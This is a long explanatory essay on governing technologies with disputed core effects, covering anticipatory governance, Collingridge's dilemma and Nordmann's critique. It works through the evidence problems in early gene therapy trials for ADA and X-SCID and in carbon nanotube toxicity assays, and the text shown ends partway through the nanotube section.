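# Governing technologies whose core effects are disputed: gene therapy, nanomaterials, brain stimulation and frontier AI

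## What it means to govern a technology whose effects are disputed

Regulators usually act on a technology's effects. A medicines agency approves a drug because it treats a disease, and a chemicals agency restricts a solvent because it poisons people. A technology's core effect is the one on which the case for using or restricting it rests. Competent researchers who test the same new technology often disagree about its core effect, unsure whether it does what its promoters claim or what its critics fear. Officials still have to allow it, restrict it, fund it or wait. Scholars of technology policy have worked on this problem since the 1970s, first as technology assessment and more recently as anticipatory governance, the effort to build a society's capacity to manage an emerging technology while people can still steer it.

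Carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that industry expected to use in huge quantities, are an example. Wörle-Knirsch, Pulskamp and Krug (2006), in *Oops they did it again! Carbon nanotubes hoax scientists in viability assays*, compared several tests of whether nanotubes kill cells. One standard test put the toxicity at roughly 50 percent, according to a news report, *Nano World* (2006). A closely related test and three others showed none. The team traced the high reading to crystals that the test itself formed on the nanotubes. Before this discovery, an official deciding how workers should handle the material could have cited a laboratory result for or against strict precautions.

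### Anticipatory governance

The term "anticipatory governance" took hold through nanotechnology. In 2003 the US Congress passed a law on nanotechnology research that required public input and attention to social questions, and the National Science Foundation then funded two university centres to study those questions. *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) described anticipatory governance as the ability to "collectively imagine, critique, and thereby shape the issues" that new technologies raise (quoted in Selin, 2014, *Negotiating Plausibility*). *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) described the idea that guided the centre at Arizona State University as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible".

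The capacity has three parts. Foresight means working out several plausible futures for a technology so that people can discuss them. The Arizona centre ran a scenario workshop with a laboratory that wanted to build a table-top device for detecting disease before symptoms appear, and the researchers changed the focus of their work afterwards. Engagement means involving the public. In 2008 the centre gathered lay people in six places across the United States to deliberate on nanotechnology and human enhancement. Integration has social scientists work alongside scientists and engineers, and one project trained ten doctoral students for twenty such laboratory studies on three continents. Guston adds that the parts have to run together, since the public needs scenarios to deliberate on and researchers need to know what the public values. He reports changes in what researchers noticed and did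 but no improved regulatory decisions, and the account is the centre's own.

He is more directly useful to a regulator when he discusses the choice of instruments. Debates about new technologies tend to shrink to two options, "doing" and "banning", and he lists several between them: licences, liability rules, intellectual property rights, treaties, standards, testing regimes and codes of conduct. For an official with contradictory nanotube results, a testing regime is the obvious candidate. Requiring suppliers to run more than one kind of test costs far less than a ban and addresses what is in doubt.

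The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based policy research body with 38 member countries, turned the idea into advice for governments. Its *Emerging technology governance* (2023) sketched the approach, and its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) gave it five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international cooperation. The framework keeps foresight under the name of strategic intelligence, which includes horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of important technologies. It also keeps engagement, and it includes integration as a recommendation to encourage research across disciplines. Its regulatory advice is more detailed than anything in Guston, with recommendations such as repeated cycles of assessment and sandboxes, in which firms try out a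 product under a regulator's supervision.

Two of the recommendations bear directly on disputed effects. Where evidence is thin, the OECD favours rules that specify an outcome, and at the international level it urges governments to develop "agreed forms of evidence and evidence-making". Neither recommendation covers what a government should do while experts still disagree about what counts as evidence. The advice is deliberately general, and the OECD expects governments to apply it differently to quantum computing, where risks and benefits are more speculative, than to synthetic biology, where industrial production has begun. The OECD's *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* describes more specific toolkits that the organisation has since built on this advice, one for neurotechnology and one, developed with the World Health Organization, for assessing new health technologies.

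### Collingridge's dilemma

Much of this work responds to a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they learn of them while they can still change the technology, which rarely happens. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows enough to justify it, and by the time the harm is plain, change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but no one could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Once these were obvious, so many other things depended on the car that altering it meant altering them too.

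Collingridge did not expect better prediction to help. He advised people to prefer decisions he called corrigible, whose mistakes are discovered quickly and cost little to fix. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers often cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of his argument. They recover some of his other suggestions, such as keeping several technical options open, and note that a system of many small units leaves more room to change course than one that depends on a few very large ones.

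Croy finds a gap in Collingridge's advice to keep technologies corrigible. Corrigibility costs money, because someone has to monitor for errors and flexible systems tend to be more expensive than rigid ones. Deciding how much to spend on it requires predicting how bad the mistakes are likely to be, and Collingridge had ruled out such predictions. In 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of a programme to monitor exhaust fumes. Croy concludes, more modestly, that knowledge comes by degrees, and that while there is little of it, developers should keep at least some easily corrected options among those they pursue.

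The dilemma also assumes that a technology's effects become clear with time. That holds for the motor car, whose smog is hard to miss, but it may fail elsewhere. A weak treatment or a slow poison can stay on the market for decades without anybody learning what it does, unless someone runs a test that can detect its effects. An official who waits for the facts may therefore learn nothing, while the technology spreads and changing course becomes harder.

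### Nordmann's objection and the replies

Early action relies on claims about the future. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007), a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, objected that ethicists had grown careless with these claims. They would begin a sentence with a technology that might conceivably exist ("if") and end it with a consequence that needs attention now ("then"), losing sight of the uncertainty along the way. By this reasoning, if engineers could connect brains directly to machines, the law must protect people from mind-reading, and if molecular manufacturing arrives within 20 to 50 years, governments must prepare for global abundance.

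One of Nordmann's cases concerns totally immobilised patients who could spell words on a screen by concentrating. In 2002 they did so at 2 bits a minute, and four years later at 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute. According to the draft minutes of an expert workshop, the speed might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann accepts the measurements but objects to carrying the rate forward, and he doubts that spelling by concentrating lies on the same line of development as communicating thoughts.

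Nordmann objects to this pattern for two practical reasons. Ethical concern is scarce, so attention to incredible futures draws it away from technologies already in use. The pattern also reverses the burden of proof, because doubters have to refute the imagined future when those who assert it ought to supply evidence. He also criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that people should consider the possibility of human-level artificial intelligence by 2050 because nobody could rule it out. This example has aged worst of all Nordmann's examples, since AI has come much closer to what Bostrom had in mind than a reader of the paper would have expected in 2007. Some speculative "ifs" come true, and Nordmann's critique gives no way to tell in advance which ones will.

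Nordmann was not arguing against acting under uncertainty, though. He contrasted his examples with global warming, where he thought the public and politicians had first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. He also named nanoparticle toxicity as a real problem that had emerged after a period of speculation. He wanted people to spend their time on questions of this kind, such as a dispute over what happens to cells in a dish today.

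Defenders of anticipatory governance reply that they do not predict. Guston says his centre puts several plausible futures up for discussion rather than pursuing a single expected one. The OECD likewise says that forecasting the path of a particular technology is difficult or even impossible, but that exploring possible paths can give governments options they would otherwise lack.

In a later paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann challenges anticipatory governance itself. He argues that people can prepare without knowing the future. Firefighters train for an aircraft crashing into a nuclear plant, and pilots for engine failure in a thunderstorm, because versions of these accidents have happened before. Trying too hard to picture the future can even make people overlook what already exists. His example is fracking, an old idea that caught policymakers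 off guard because they were looking to the latest research for future energy sources. He would rather ask historians how earlier promises turned out.

Some positions fall in between. In *Explorative nanophilosophy*, Grunwald accepts speculation about future technologies as long as people are clear about what kind of knowledge it is and do not pass it off as applied ethics. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), a reply to a wider set of critics, claims only that bringing previously excluded people into the discussion can help with governing technology, though it may not solve the problem. Practice has also lagged behind the theory. *Enacting anticipatory heuristics* (2023) reviewed 17 anticipatory exercises. Most explored a technology's possible impacts, and only five openly questioned the purposes it was supposed to serve. Some of those five still took the technology's goals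 largely as given, which is close to the habit Nordmann complained of. An official can use part of his critique by finding out how good the evidence is for the "if" before working through the "then".

### Disputes over benefit, harm and measurement

That evidence can be in doubt in several ways, which public arguments often confuse. People may disagree over whether a promised benefit exists. When Guston wrote in 2010, most nanotechnology products on sale showed little sign of the revolutionary potential that had justified the investment. People may disagree over whether a feared harm exists, as they did over nanotubes. They may also disagree over whether a given test measures the benefit or harm at all, which is easy to overlook because it usually looks like a disagreement over whether the benefit or harm exists.

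Showing that a test is flawed does not settle whether the material is harmful. The finding about the crystals removed one reason to think nanotubes toxic, but gave no reason to think them safe. In *A new approach to the toxicity testing of carbon-based nanomaterials*, a study that avoided dyes, nanotube samples still harmed cells, and more strongly than carbon black, a soot-like powder. According to a laboratory protocol from nanopartikel.info, an information site on nanomaterials, this kind of interference can produce false negatives as well as false positives, so a faulty test may also hide real toxicity. People often make the same mistake about benefits. A critic shows that a trial was badly run and concludes that the treatment does not work, when the bad trial only leaves the question open.

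It also matters whether a core effect is beneficial, harmful or both. Correcting a disease is only beneficial, and any harm a therapy does to the patient comes from something else, such as a side effect. A packaging material's toxicity to cells is only harmful. A dual-use ability is both beneficial and harmful. For example, a tool that finds weaknesses in software helps owners repair them and attackers exploit them, and a better tool helps both more.

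Doubt therefore has different consequences depending on the kind of effect in dispute. If a purely beneficial effect turns out not to exist, the case for allowing the technology fails, because nothing offsets its costs and side effects, while if a purely harmful effect turns out not to exist, the case for restriction fails. With a dual-use ability, both cases depend on how strong the ability is. If it proves weak, restricting it would protect hardly anyone, but hardly anyone would miss it either. If it proves strong, there are stronger reasons both to allow it and to restrict it, and officials still have to choose.

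### Effect size, artifacts and the regulator's two errors

Even a sound test can mislead an official who asks only whether it found an effect. Effect size measures how large a difference is, not whether researchers can tell it apart from chance. A trial with enough patients can detect a difference too small for any of them to notice, and a trial with too few can miss a large difference. A summary could call two materials "toxic" when one kills half the cells it touches and the other kills one in two hundred, though they hardly call for the same rule.

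Researchers measure a treatment's effect by comparing the people or cells that receive it with a control group that is alike in other respects but doesn't receive it. Patients often get better on their own, and without a control group that recovery would look like an effect of the drug or device. Patients also often feel better because they expect to, so many trials give the control group a convincing imitation of the treatment, known as a sham.

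A measurement artifact is a result produced by the test, or by the way researchers score it, rather than by the thing being tested. An ordinary control group may not expose one. In a nanotube experiment, the untreated cells contain no nanotubes, so the test works normally on them and the comparison looks valid. According to a news story on TMCnet (2006), the apparent toxicity stayed the same regardless of how many nanotubes the cells received or how long they were exposed. This suggested an artifact, because a real poison normally does more damage at a higher dose. Running more samples through the same flawed test would only have made the wrong answer more precise.

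An official who has to decide on disputed evidence can err by acting on an effect that doesn't exist or by ignoring one that does. The kind of effect determines who is harmed by the mistake.

| Core effect | Acting on it when it is absent | Ignoring it when it is real |
|---|---|---|
| A cure | Patients pay for a useless treatment and run its risks | Patients go without a treatment that works |
| A poison | Firms withdraw or redesign a harmless product | Workers and consumers fall ill |
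| A dual-use ability, such as finding software flaws | Developers and officials spend effort on safeguards that protect nobody | Attackers get a working tool before defenders have prepared |

Winickoff (2023), presenting the OECD's work, describes a similar trade-off in terms of time. Early rules may be misguided and hold back useful work, while late ones may come after the technology is already entrenched.

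Asking for stronger proof before acting makes false alarms rarer but missed effects more common. A better test can reduce both errors, so spending money on the test is often more useful than arguing further about the result. Until a better test exists, how much proof to ask for depends on which mistake would do more damage and, as Collingridge would add, which would be easier to reverse. A government can drop a rule about nanotube handling within a year if the material proves harmless, but it has no comparable remedy for workers who spent that year breathing in something toxic.

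## Early gene therapy: trials that could not show whether the treatment worked

Gene therapy treats disease by giving a patient's cells a working copy of a gene. In many inherited diseases, one faulty gene leaves the body unable to make a protein it needs. A working copy should let cells make that protein and so remove the cause of the disease. A team at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) first tried this with official approval in 1990. Within five years, researchers had transferred genes into nearly 600 people, but no trial had clearly shown that the genes made patients better.

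### How gene transfer was meant to work

Researchers deliver a gene with a carrier, or vector. Most early vectors were viruses, which enter cells efficiently. Researchers removed the genes that a virus needs to multiply and put the therapeutic gene in their place. Most trials used retroviruses, which insert their genetic material into the chromosomes of the cells they infect. When a treated cell divides, its descendants inherit the new gene, so one treatment might last for life. However, retroviruses infect only dividing cells and insert the gene at an unpredictable place, where it may disturb the cell's own genes.

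In *Human Gene Therapy* (1984), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, expected doctors to start with patients who had severe, rapidly fatal diseases and no better prospect of treatment. Doctors would probably take cells from the patient's bone marrow, add the gene in the laboratory and put the cells back. Marrow contains the stem cells that make new blood cells throughout life, so correcting them could correct the blood permanently.

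The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) describes an earlier attempt, made between 1970 and 1973. Doctors infected two young patients who lacked the enzyme arginase with an unmodified animal virus, hoping that it would supply an arginase gene. Neither patient improved. Years later, researchers sequenced the virus and found that it has no arginase gene, so the experiment had not tested gene transfer.

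### The 1990 trial for ADA deficiency

The NIH team chose a disease with a simple cause. Children with adenosine deaminase (ADA) deficiency lack an enzyme that clears a toxic by-product from the body. The by-product kills T cells, the white blood cells that direct the immune response, and without treatment most of these children die of an infection. A bone marrow transplant from a matching relative can cure the disease. Children without a donor can have injections of PEG-ADA, a long-lasting form of the missing enzyme, which improves most patients' health but does not cure them. Their immune cells often decline again after some years.

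The two girls who took part, aged four and nine, had no matching donor and were already on PEG-ADA. The team took blood from each girl, grew her T cells in culture, exposed them to a retrovirus carrying the ADA gene and returned them 9 to 12 days later. The younger girl had 11 infusions starting in September 1990, and the older girl had 12 starting in January 1991. The team used T cells rather than stem cells because earlier work on the stem cells of monkeys and other primates had produced only weak, short-lived gene activity.

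*Results From First Human Gene Therapy Clinical Trial* (1995), a news release from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), summarized four years of results that the investigators published in October 1995. The younger girl's T cell count reached the normal range within six months and was still there two years after her last infusion. ADA activity in her T cells rose from almost nothing to nearly half her parents' level. The older girl's T cell count also rose, and both girls responded to skin tests that had drawn no reaction before. The younger girl, who had spent much of her life isolated at home, was going to school. The investigators concluded that gene therapy could safely help some children with the disease when doctors added it to their existing treatment.

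The girls had clearly improved, but several things besides the gene could explain why, most obviously the enzyme drug PEG-ADA. The investigators had kept both girls on it so that nobody had to withhold a life-saving drug to test an unproven treatment. This made the trial acceptable, but it also meant that no measurement isolated the gene's effect.

The infusions themselves might also have explained the improvement. About 1 percent or less of the older girl's T cells took up the gene, and the ADA activity in her T cells hardly rose, yet her immune system improved on many of the same tests as the younger girl's. The investigators suggested that growing and stimulating T cells outside the body might have helped regardless of the gene, but they also noted that 1 percent of her T cells could still amount to billions of cells making the enzyme. A control patient given cultured cells without the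 gene, the equivalent of a sham, would have helped to separate these explanations, but the trial had none.

The older girl's T cell function before treatment was also uncertain. Four months before treatment, her T cells performed poorly in a test of their ability to kill foreign cells, but cells that the team froze on the day treatment began performed normally when tested later. This much variation before treatment makes an improvement hard to measure.

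The best evidence that the gene was helping was that both girls' immune function kept improving after the investigators cut their PEG-ADA dose by more than half. Other patients had usually got worse after similar cuts. But this compares two children with patients outside the trial, and both girls were still receiving some PEG-ADA. Stopping the drug completely would have been a much stronger test. Michael Blaese, who led the study, told NHGRI that as a scientist he "would very much like to know the answer", but as the girls' doctor he was not willing to risk their health to get it.

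Muul, Tuschong and colleagues (2003) later found, in *Persistence and expression of the adenosine deaminase gene for 12 years*, that about 20 percent of the younger girl's lymphocytes, the white blood cells that include T cells, still carried and used the gene ten years after her last infusion. In the older girl the figure was below 0.1 percent, with no detectable gene activity, and she had developed lasting antibodies against components of the gene transfer system. The younger girl's result showed that a transferred gene could stay active in human blood for a decade, which many people had doubted, but it did not show that the gene was keeping her well, because both girls were still taking a reduced dose of PEG-ADA. Gene activity is a surrogate endpoint, a measurable stand-in for the outcome that matters to patients. US regulators later relied on a surrogate of this kind when they gave a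 form of conditional approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy.

### Public review of safety and consent

The ADA trial went through unusually extensive review. Besides NIH's internal panels and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States, it needed the approval of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. NIH had set up this committee in 1974 because scientists and the public worried about the risks of combining DNA from different sources. According to Brown's *Zooming Through Review*, the committee had 14 independent scientists and nine representatives of the public, and it reviewed gene therapy proposals from any researcher or organisation with NIH funding. It discussed each proposal in public. The encyclopedia article *Human Gene Transfer Research* contrasts this with the FDA's review, which a public agency carried out but not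 in the open.

Past misconduct had strengthened support for this system. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients with an inherited blood disorder, one in Italy and one in Israel, without the committee's approval. The Institute of Medicine reports that he allegedly did not tell the Israeli ethics board that the procedure involved recombinant DNA. The scandal made many scientists more willing to accept tighter rules to protect patients.

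Reviewers mainly asked whether a proposal was safe enough to try and whether patients understood what they were agreeing to. The Office of Technology Assessment had set a low standard for benefit, as is unavoidable for a first experiment. It wanted evidence that a treatment was safe, technically possible and ethically acceptable, and that it "might prove beneficial". Companies would have to prove benefit later, when they asked the FDA for permission to sell a product, but the FDA had still not approved any gene therapy product by November 2013. Meanwhile, the number of approved trials could grow quickly without anyone having to show that the earlier ones had worked.

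### The Orkin-Motulsky report

By 1995 the growth had begun to worry Harold Varmus, the director of NIH, who appointed a panel to assess the agency's spending on the field. The panel, chaired by the medical geneticists Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky, counted 106 approved trial protocols and 597 people who had already undergone gene transfer (Orkin and Motulsky 1995, *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment*). NIH was spending about $200 million a year on related research, and industry was spending more. The panel found that no protocol had definitively demonstrated a benefit to patients, "despite anecdotal claims of successful therapy".

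The panel cited the ADA trial as one example. It agreed that doctors had been right to give PEG-ADA, but said that the drug made the gene's effect hard to judge. It added that some of the first patients had unusually mild symptoms before treatment, which left less room for visible improvement. In a trial for an inherited disorder that causes very high cholesterol, the five patients showed little or no change.

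Most of the faults the panel named would have made even a working treatment hard to recognize. The vectors reached too few cells. In species other than mice, researchers had put genes into at most 10 percent of marrow stem cells. In patients the rate was often so low that they could not measure the resulting protein directly, so they relied on methods sensitive enough to detect traces of the gene's activity. Such methods can show that a gene is present and switched on in some cells, but not that it makes enough protein to help anyone.

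Many trials also lacked suitable controls and had not defined what biochemical or medical change would count as success. A negative result from such a trial was as uninformative as a positive one, because nobody could tell whether the approach was wrong or the gene had never reached the target cells. The panel wanted every study to test a specific hypothesis with measurements fixed in advance, so that investigators could also learn from failures.

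It also gave examples of small studies that had been informative. In "gene marking" studies, researchers labelled cells with a harmless gene and later looked for it in tumours that had come back, to find out where the cancer cells had come from. Other researchers gave cells from the same HIV patient different antiviral genes and compared how long each group of cells survived. Comparing cells within one patient removes many of the differences that make results from separate patients hard to compare, and it works with only a few people. The early trials could therefore have taught researchers more, despite their small size.

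The panel was especially critical of publicity from researchers, companies and the press, which had given the public the impression that gene therapy already worked. It feared that people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs, might take less care of their lungs while they waited for a cure, and that couples at risk of having a child with a fatal disorder might count on a treatment that did not exist. Exaggerating an unproven benefit can therefore do harm even when the treatment itself is safe.

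### Why the panel still backed clinical studies

Despite these findings, the panel decided that clinical studies were appropriate at that time, mainly because animals could not answer the most important questions. Mice with the cystic fibrosis mutation get blocked intestines but not the lung disease seen in people, and there were no satisfactory animal models of many cancers or AIDS. Human trials had also revealed unexpected problems. High doses of an adenovirus vector, made from a cold virus, had caused severe inflammation in cystic fibrosis patients, and researchers were already redesigning the vector in response.

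The other side had a strong argument, and part of it came from the panel itself. No one had yet permanently cured a genetic disease in an animal by adding a gene to its body cells, and the panel admitted that such a cure would increase confidence in the whole approach. But it thought the field should do more basic research and run better trials at the same time.

The panel applied the same reasoning to funding and advised against special treatment for gene therapy. It said that gene therapy proposals should compete with all other medical research in ordinary expert review, and that NIH should not create review committees for the field, expand its gene therapy centres or pay for more vector production. It saw no sign that a shortage of money was holding trials back. Nobody knew which vectors would turn out best, so a large national programme to manufacture them risked investing in the wrong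 ones.

Special funding would also favour one route to a cure over others that might be better. The panel gave the example of the drugs now called statins, which prevent heart disease and which researchers found by studying how the body regulates cholesterol. The panel suspected that in the climate of 1995, scientists who found a disease gene would have thought first of gene therapy and might have missed such drugs. It noted that NIH's own laboratories devoted about 5 percent of their budget to gene therapy, compared with 1 percent of NIH's grants to outside researchers. It told the directors of NIH's institutes not to add gene therapy projects merely to "round out" their programmes.

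These recommendations made sense while gene therapy's benefit was in doubt but still plausible. They let trials continue, and they could be changed later because the panel asked NIH to review the investment periodically. If a trial succeeded, NIH could raise the budget, and it would still have the money it had not spent on vector factories.

### Objections from industry and the investigators

Companies disliked the report's tone more than its scientific findings. Brown's *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report* quoted Alan Smith, the head of research at Genzyme, a biotechnology company. Smith agreed that the field needed much more basic research and that hype did not help. But he said that a business has to raise money, and that people had accused the whole biotechnology industry of hype in its early days. The need to raise money explains the exaggeration but is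 not evidence for the claims. The panel had warned that companies could use premature trials and uncritical reports of results to attract investors.

James Wilson, who directed the gene therapy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, predicted that academic and commercial programmes would react differently. He belonged to both groups, as he had also founded and advised a gene therapy company, Genovo. The panel had worried that investigators with ties to a company might find it harder to judge their own results.

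A better objection is that early trials were never meant to prove benefit. Human Genome News' *Five-Year Status of Gene Therapy Evaluated* (1996) summarized a review which found that nearly all the studies were Phase I trials, the first stage of human testing, which tests safety. According to the review, it was too early to judge whether gene therapy worked or even to predict its promise. Orkin and Motulsky accepted that the studies had not been designed to measure benefit. This means the trials should not be called failures for not showing benefit, but it also undermines earlier claims that they were successes.

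In *Gene therapy* (1999), Richard Morgan and Blaese, both investigators on the ADA trial, admitted that early hopes of a quick medical revolution had been wrong. They also thought that critics had overreacted by declaring the field dead. They said the early clinical studies had exposed technical problems and redirected research toward solving them. The panel gave a similar reason for allowing clinical studies to continue.

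### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

While the panel was asking for stricter standards, public review of trials was already shrinking. Brown reports that in the summer of 1995 the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, under pressure from researchers who wanted faster decisions, stopped reviewing every proposal and reviewed only those that departed from familiar methods. In 1997 NIH gave up its power to approve individual trials. The committee could still discuss trials and give advice, but the FDA decided whether they went ahead.

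In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where Wilson directed the gene therapy institute. The researchers had given him an adenovirus vector, which set off a fatal immune response. His disease was under reasonable control, so he had much to lose and little to gain from a first test of safety. *Human Gene Transfer Research* points out that he was closer to a healthy volunteer than to the desperately ill patients of most earlier trials.

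Severe reactions to adenovirus were not a complete surprise, since Orkin and Motulsky had described the inflammation it caused in cystic fibrosis patients four years earlier. Inquiries after the death found that researchers elsewhere had not reported serious adverse events to NIH, although its guidelines required it. Researchers running a single small trial may see one bad reaction and attribute it to the patient's illness, while a reviewer with reports from twenty trials of similar vectors can see a pattern. NIH's public review was best placed to find such patterns, but it could not do so without the reports.

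The university and the researchers faced severe sanctions. Varmus set up a working group of scientists, doctors, ethicists and members of the public to consider whether the system of oversight and public discussion was still appropriate, and in particular what the committee should do (NIH 2000). The committee continued its public reviews of novel trials for almost two more decades. In 2014 the Institute of Medicine judged that much gene transfer research was now established, and that experience had resolved many of the early uncertainties. NIH (2019) then stopped requiring researchers to submit their protocols to it, on the grounds that the FDA and local review boards already did the same work.

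### Clear benefit and leukaemia in the X-SCID trial

In the year Gelsinger died, doctors in Paris began a trial for another inherited immune deficiency, X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (X-SCID). Boys with X-SCID lack a working copy of a gene for part of the receptors immune cells use to receive growth signals, so they produce almost no T cells. The doctors took stem cells from the boys' bone marrow, added the gene with a retrovirus and returned the cells.

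Here the benefit was easy to see even without a control group. The children had almost no T cells to begin with, and no drug could replace their missing receptor the way PEG-ADA replaces the missing enzyme in ADA deficiency. The low rate of gene transfer also mattered less, because only cells with the new gene could respond to growth signals and multiply. According to the review *Viral Vectors in Gene Therapy*, the children's T cell counts became normal within three to six months, and eight of the ten patients it includes had lasting benefits.

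Some of the children later developed leukaemia, and in their cells the retrovirus had inserted the therapeutic gene near LMO2, a gene that can cause cancer when it is too active. The virus carried strong control sequences to keep the therapeutic gene switched on, and these could also switch on neighbouring genes. The insertion that gave a cell its working receptor could therefore also start it on the way to cancer. The Institute of Medicine, which counts 12 patients, reports that four developed leukaemia. Chemotherapy put three of them into remission, and the fourth died. The 11 survivors, including the three in remission, had normal immune function.

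Orkin and Motulsky had warned in 1995 that repeated large doses of retrovirus could in theory cause leukaemia, and that only long-term follow-up would show whether they did. The main long-term worry of the ADA trial's investigators was also insertion near a dangerous gene, though they had seen no sign of it. Five years of trials had produced no such case, partly because so few cells had taken up the gene. A treatment that barely reaches its target is less likely to reveal its dangers, so reviewers would have been misled if they had taken the clean safety record as evidence that more effective versions were safe.

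Researchers responded by building "self-inactivating" vectors, whose strong control sequences switch themselves off before the gene enters the chromosome. *Viral Vectors in Gene Therapy* reports that nine X-SCID patients who received a retrovirus of this type had no leukaemia. If the earlier risk of four in twelve had still applied, the chance of no cases among nine patients would have been (2/3)⁹, or about 3 percent. So even a small group gave good evidence of improvement, as long as it was followed for long enough. Long follow-up was needed because some leukaemias in X-SCID trials appeared up to 14 years after treatment.

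### ADA gene therapy after 2000

ADA researchers also moved to stem cells. They gave patients a low dose of busulfan, a chemotherapy drug that makes room in the bone marrow for the corrected cells, and stopped PEG-ADA around the time of treatment. Blaese had declined to stop the enzyme in his two patients, and its continued use obscured the 1990 results. In the later trials, doctors could restart the enzyme if the gene therapy failed, and investigators counted a restart as a failure.

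*Long-term and real-world safety and efficacy of retroviral gene therapy* (2024) describes 43 children treated from 2000 to 2022 with an older type of retroviral vector that lacked the self-inactivating design. All were alive at the last check. Two years after treatment, 88 percent had needed neither long-term enzyme treatment nor a transplant from a donor. One child developed leukaemia 4.7 years after treatment and is in remission. The European Union authorised the therapy in 2016 under the name Strimvelis.

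Results with a newer vector were better still. Booth, Masiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Safety and Efficacy of Gene Therapy for Adenosine Deaminase Deficiency*, followed 62 children in the United States and Britain who received the gene in a self-inactivating lentivirus, a different type of retrovirus from those used earlier. After a median of 7.5 years, all 62 were alive. The treatment had worked in 59 of them, who had not returned to PEG-ADA or had a donor transplant or a second round of gene therapy. All but one of these 59 had also stopped antibody infusions and responded well to vaccines. None of the 62 developed leukaemia.

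The treatment's effect was therefore large, and the claim that gene therapy could correct ADA deficiency was right, although the evidence available in 1995 could not establish it. The older type of vector also let most children stop taking the enzyme drug once doctors put the gene into stem cells and prepared the marrow, so the better vector was not the only reason for the change. The later success does not show what helped the two girls in 1990, because they received the gene in different cells, without busulfan, and stayed on the enzyme drug.

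The comparison of leukaemia risk is less certain than the comparison of benefit. One case among 43 children is a rate of about 2.3 percent. If the lentivirus carried the same risk, the chance of seeing no case among 62 children would be (42/43)⁶², or about 23 percent, so the absence of cases could easily be due to chance. The case for the newer vector rests more on its design and its wider record. *Gene Therapies for Primary Immune Deficiencies* (Kohn and Kohn, 2021) reviewed that record and found that self-inactivating lentiviruses had an excellent safety profile across several immune diseases. To measure the risk in ADA deficiency itself, doctors will have to treat more children and follow them for longer.

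## Carbon nanotubes and other nanomaterials: toxicity that depended on the test

Some laboratories reported that carbon nanotubes were highly toxic to cells, while others found no toxicity. The measurements looked precise, unlike those in early gene therapy trials, which were too poor to settle the dispute over the treatment's benefits.

Nanotubes are one kind of nanomaterial, a material with at least one dimension below 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). A gram of very fine particles has far more surface than a gram of coarse ones, and other molecules stick to that surface. El Yamani, Rundén-Pran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hazard assessment of nanomaterials using in vitro toxicity assays* that this property makes nanomaterials commercially useful and lets them react with the chemicals in a laboratory test.

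### How the MTT test made living cells look dead

Toxicologists often use the MTT test to find out whether a material kills cells. A technician grows cells in small wells, adds the material to some wells and leaves the others as controls. After about a day, the technician adds a salt called MTT to all of them. Enzymes in living cells turn the salt into formazan, a purple dye that forms crystals because it does not dissolve in water. Dead cells make no dye. The technician then dissolves the crystals in a solvent and measures how much light the purple liquid absorbs.

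The result is the absorbance of the treated wells as a percentage of that of the controls. A treated well with half the colour of a control counts as having half as many living cells. Under ISO 10993-5, an international standard for such tests, a result below 70 percent means the material is toxic to cells.

Nanotubes interfere with the test after the cells have made the dye, formazan. *Carbon-Nanotube Toxicity Test Tricks Scientists* (Mgrdichian, 2006) reports that researchers in Karlsruhe used an electron microscope and saw formazan crystals covering the nanotubes and clumping everything together. Neither solvents nor heat could dissolve the clumps. Much of the dye therefore never reached the liquid that the instrument measured, and the weaker colour looked like a loss of cells.

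Wörle-Knirsch and colleagues had obtained their contradictory readings from human lung cells exposed to single-walled nanotubes for 24 hours. WST-1, a closely related test whose dye dissolves in water, contradicted MTT's figure of about 50 percent. *Carbon Nanotubes Interference with Luminescence-Based Assays* describes microscope images that showed deposits on the nanotubes from the MTT test and none on those from WST-1. The three other tests that showed no toxicity checked for an enzyme that leaks from damaged cells, a drop in the voltage that working mitochondria maintain, and a molecule that dying cells expose on their surface. The researchers recommended confirming any result with at least two independent tests and called for standard reference materials so that laboratories could compare their results.

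Water-soluble dyes only partly solved the problem. Suni, Valkama and Peltola (2025), in *Save Your Tears for the Toxicity Assays*, mixed nanotubes with the finished dyes from six common tests, including MTT and WST-1. They used no cells, so any loss of colour had to come from the nanotubes. After three hours, the usual length of the test, 5 milligrams of single-walled nanotubes per millilitre had cut the colour to an average of 48 percent of normal, and the same concentration of multi-walled nanotubes had cut it to 36 percent. Under the 70 percent rule, both would have counted as toxic. At a tenth of that concentration the figures were 87 and 82 percent, which would pass, but after 24 hours they had fallen to 68 and 58 percent.

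Suni and colleagues tested concentrations of 0.5 milligrams per millilitre and above, whereas most cell studies use between 0.001 and 0.4. Their result is most relevant to solid surfaces made with nanotubes, where local concentrations may be much higher, and it does not prove that studies at ordinary doses went wrong. But the loss of colour grew with the amount of nanotubes, so checking whether a reading worsens with dose is a less reliable way to spot an artifact, because the dye could produce the same pattern as a real poison.

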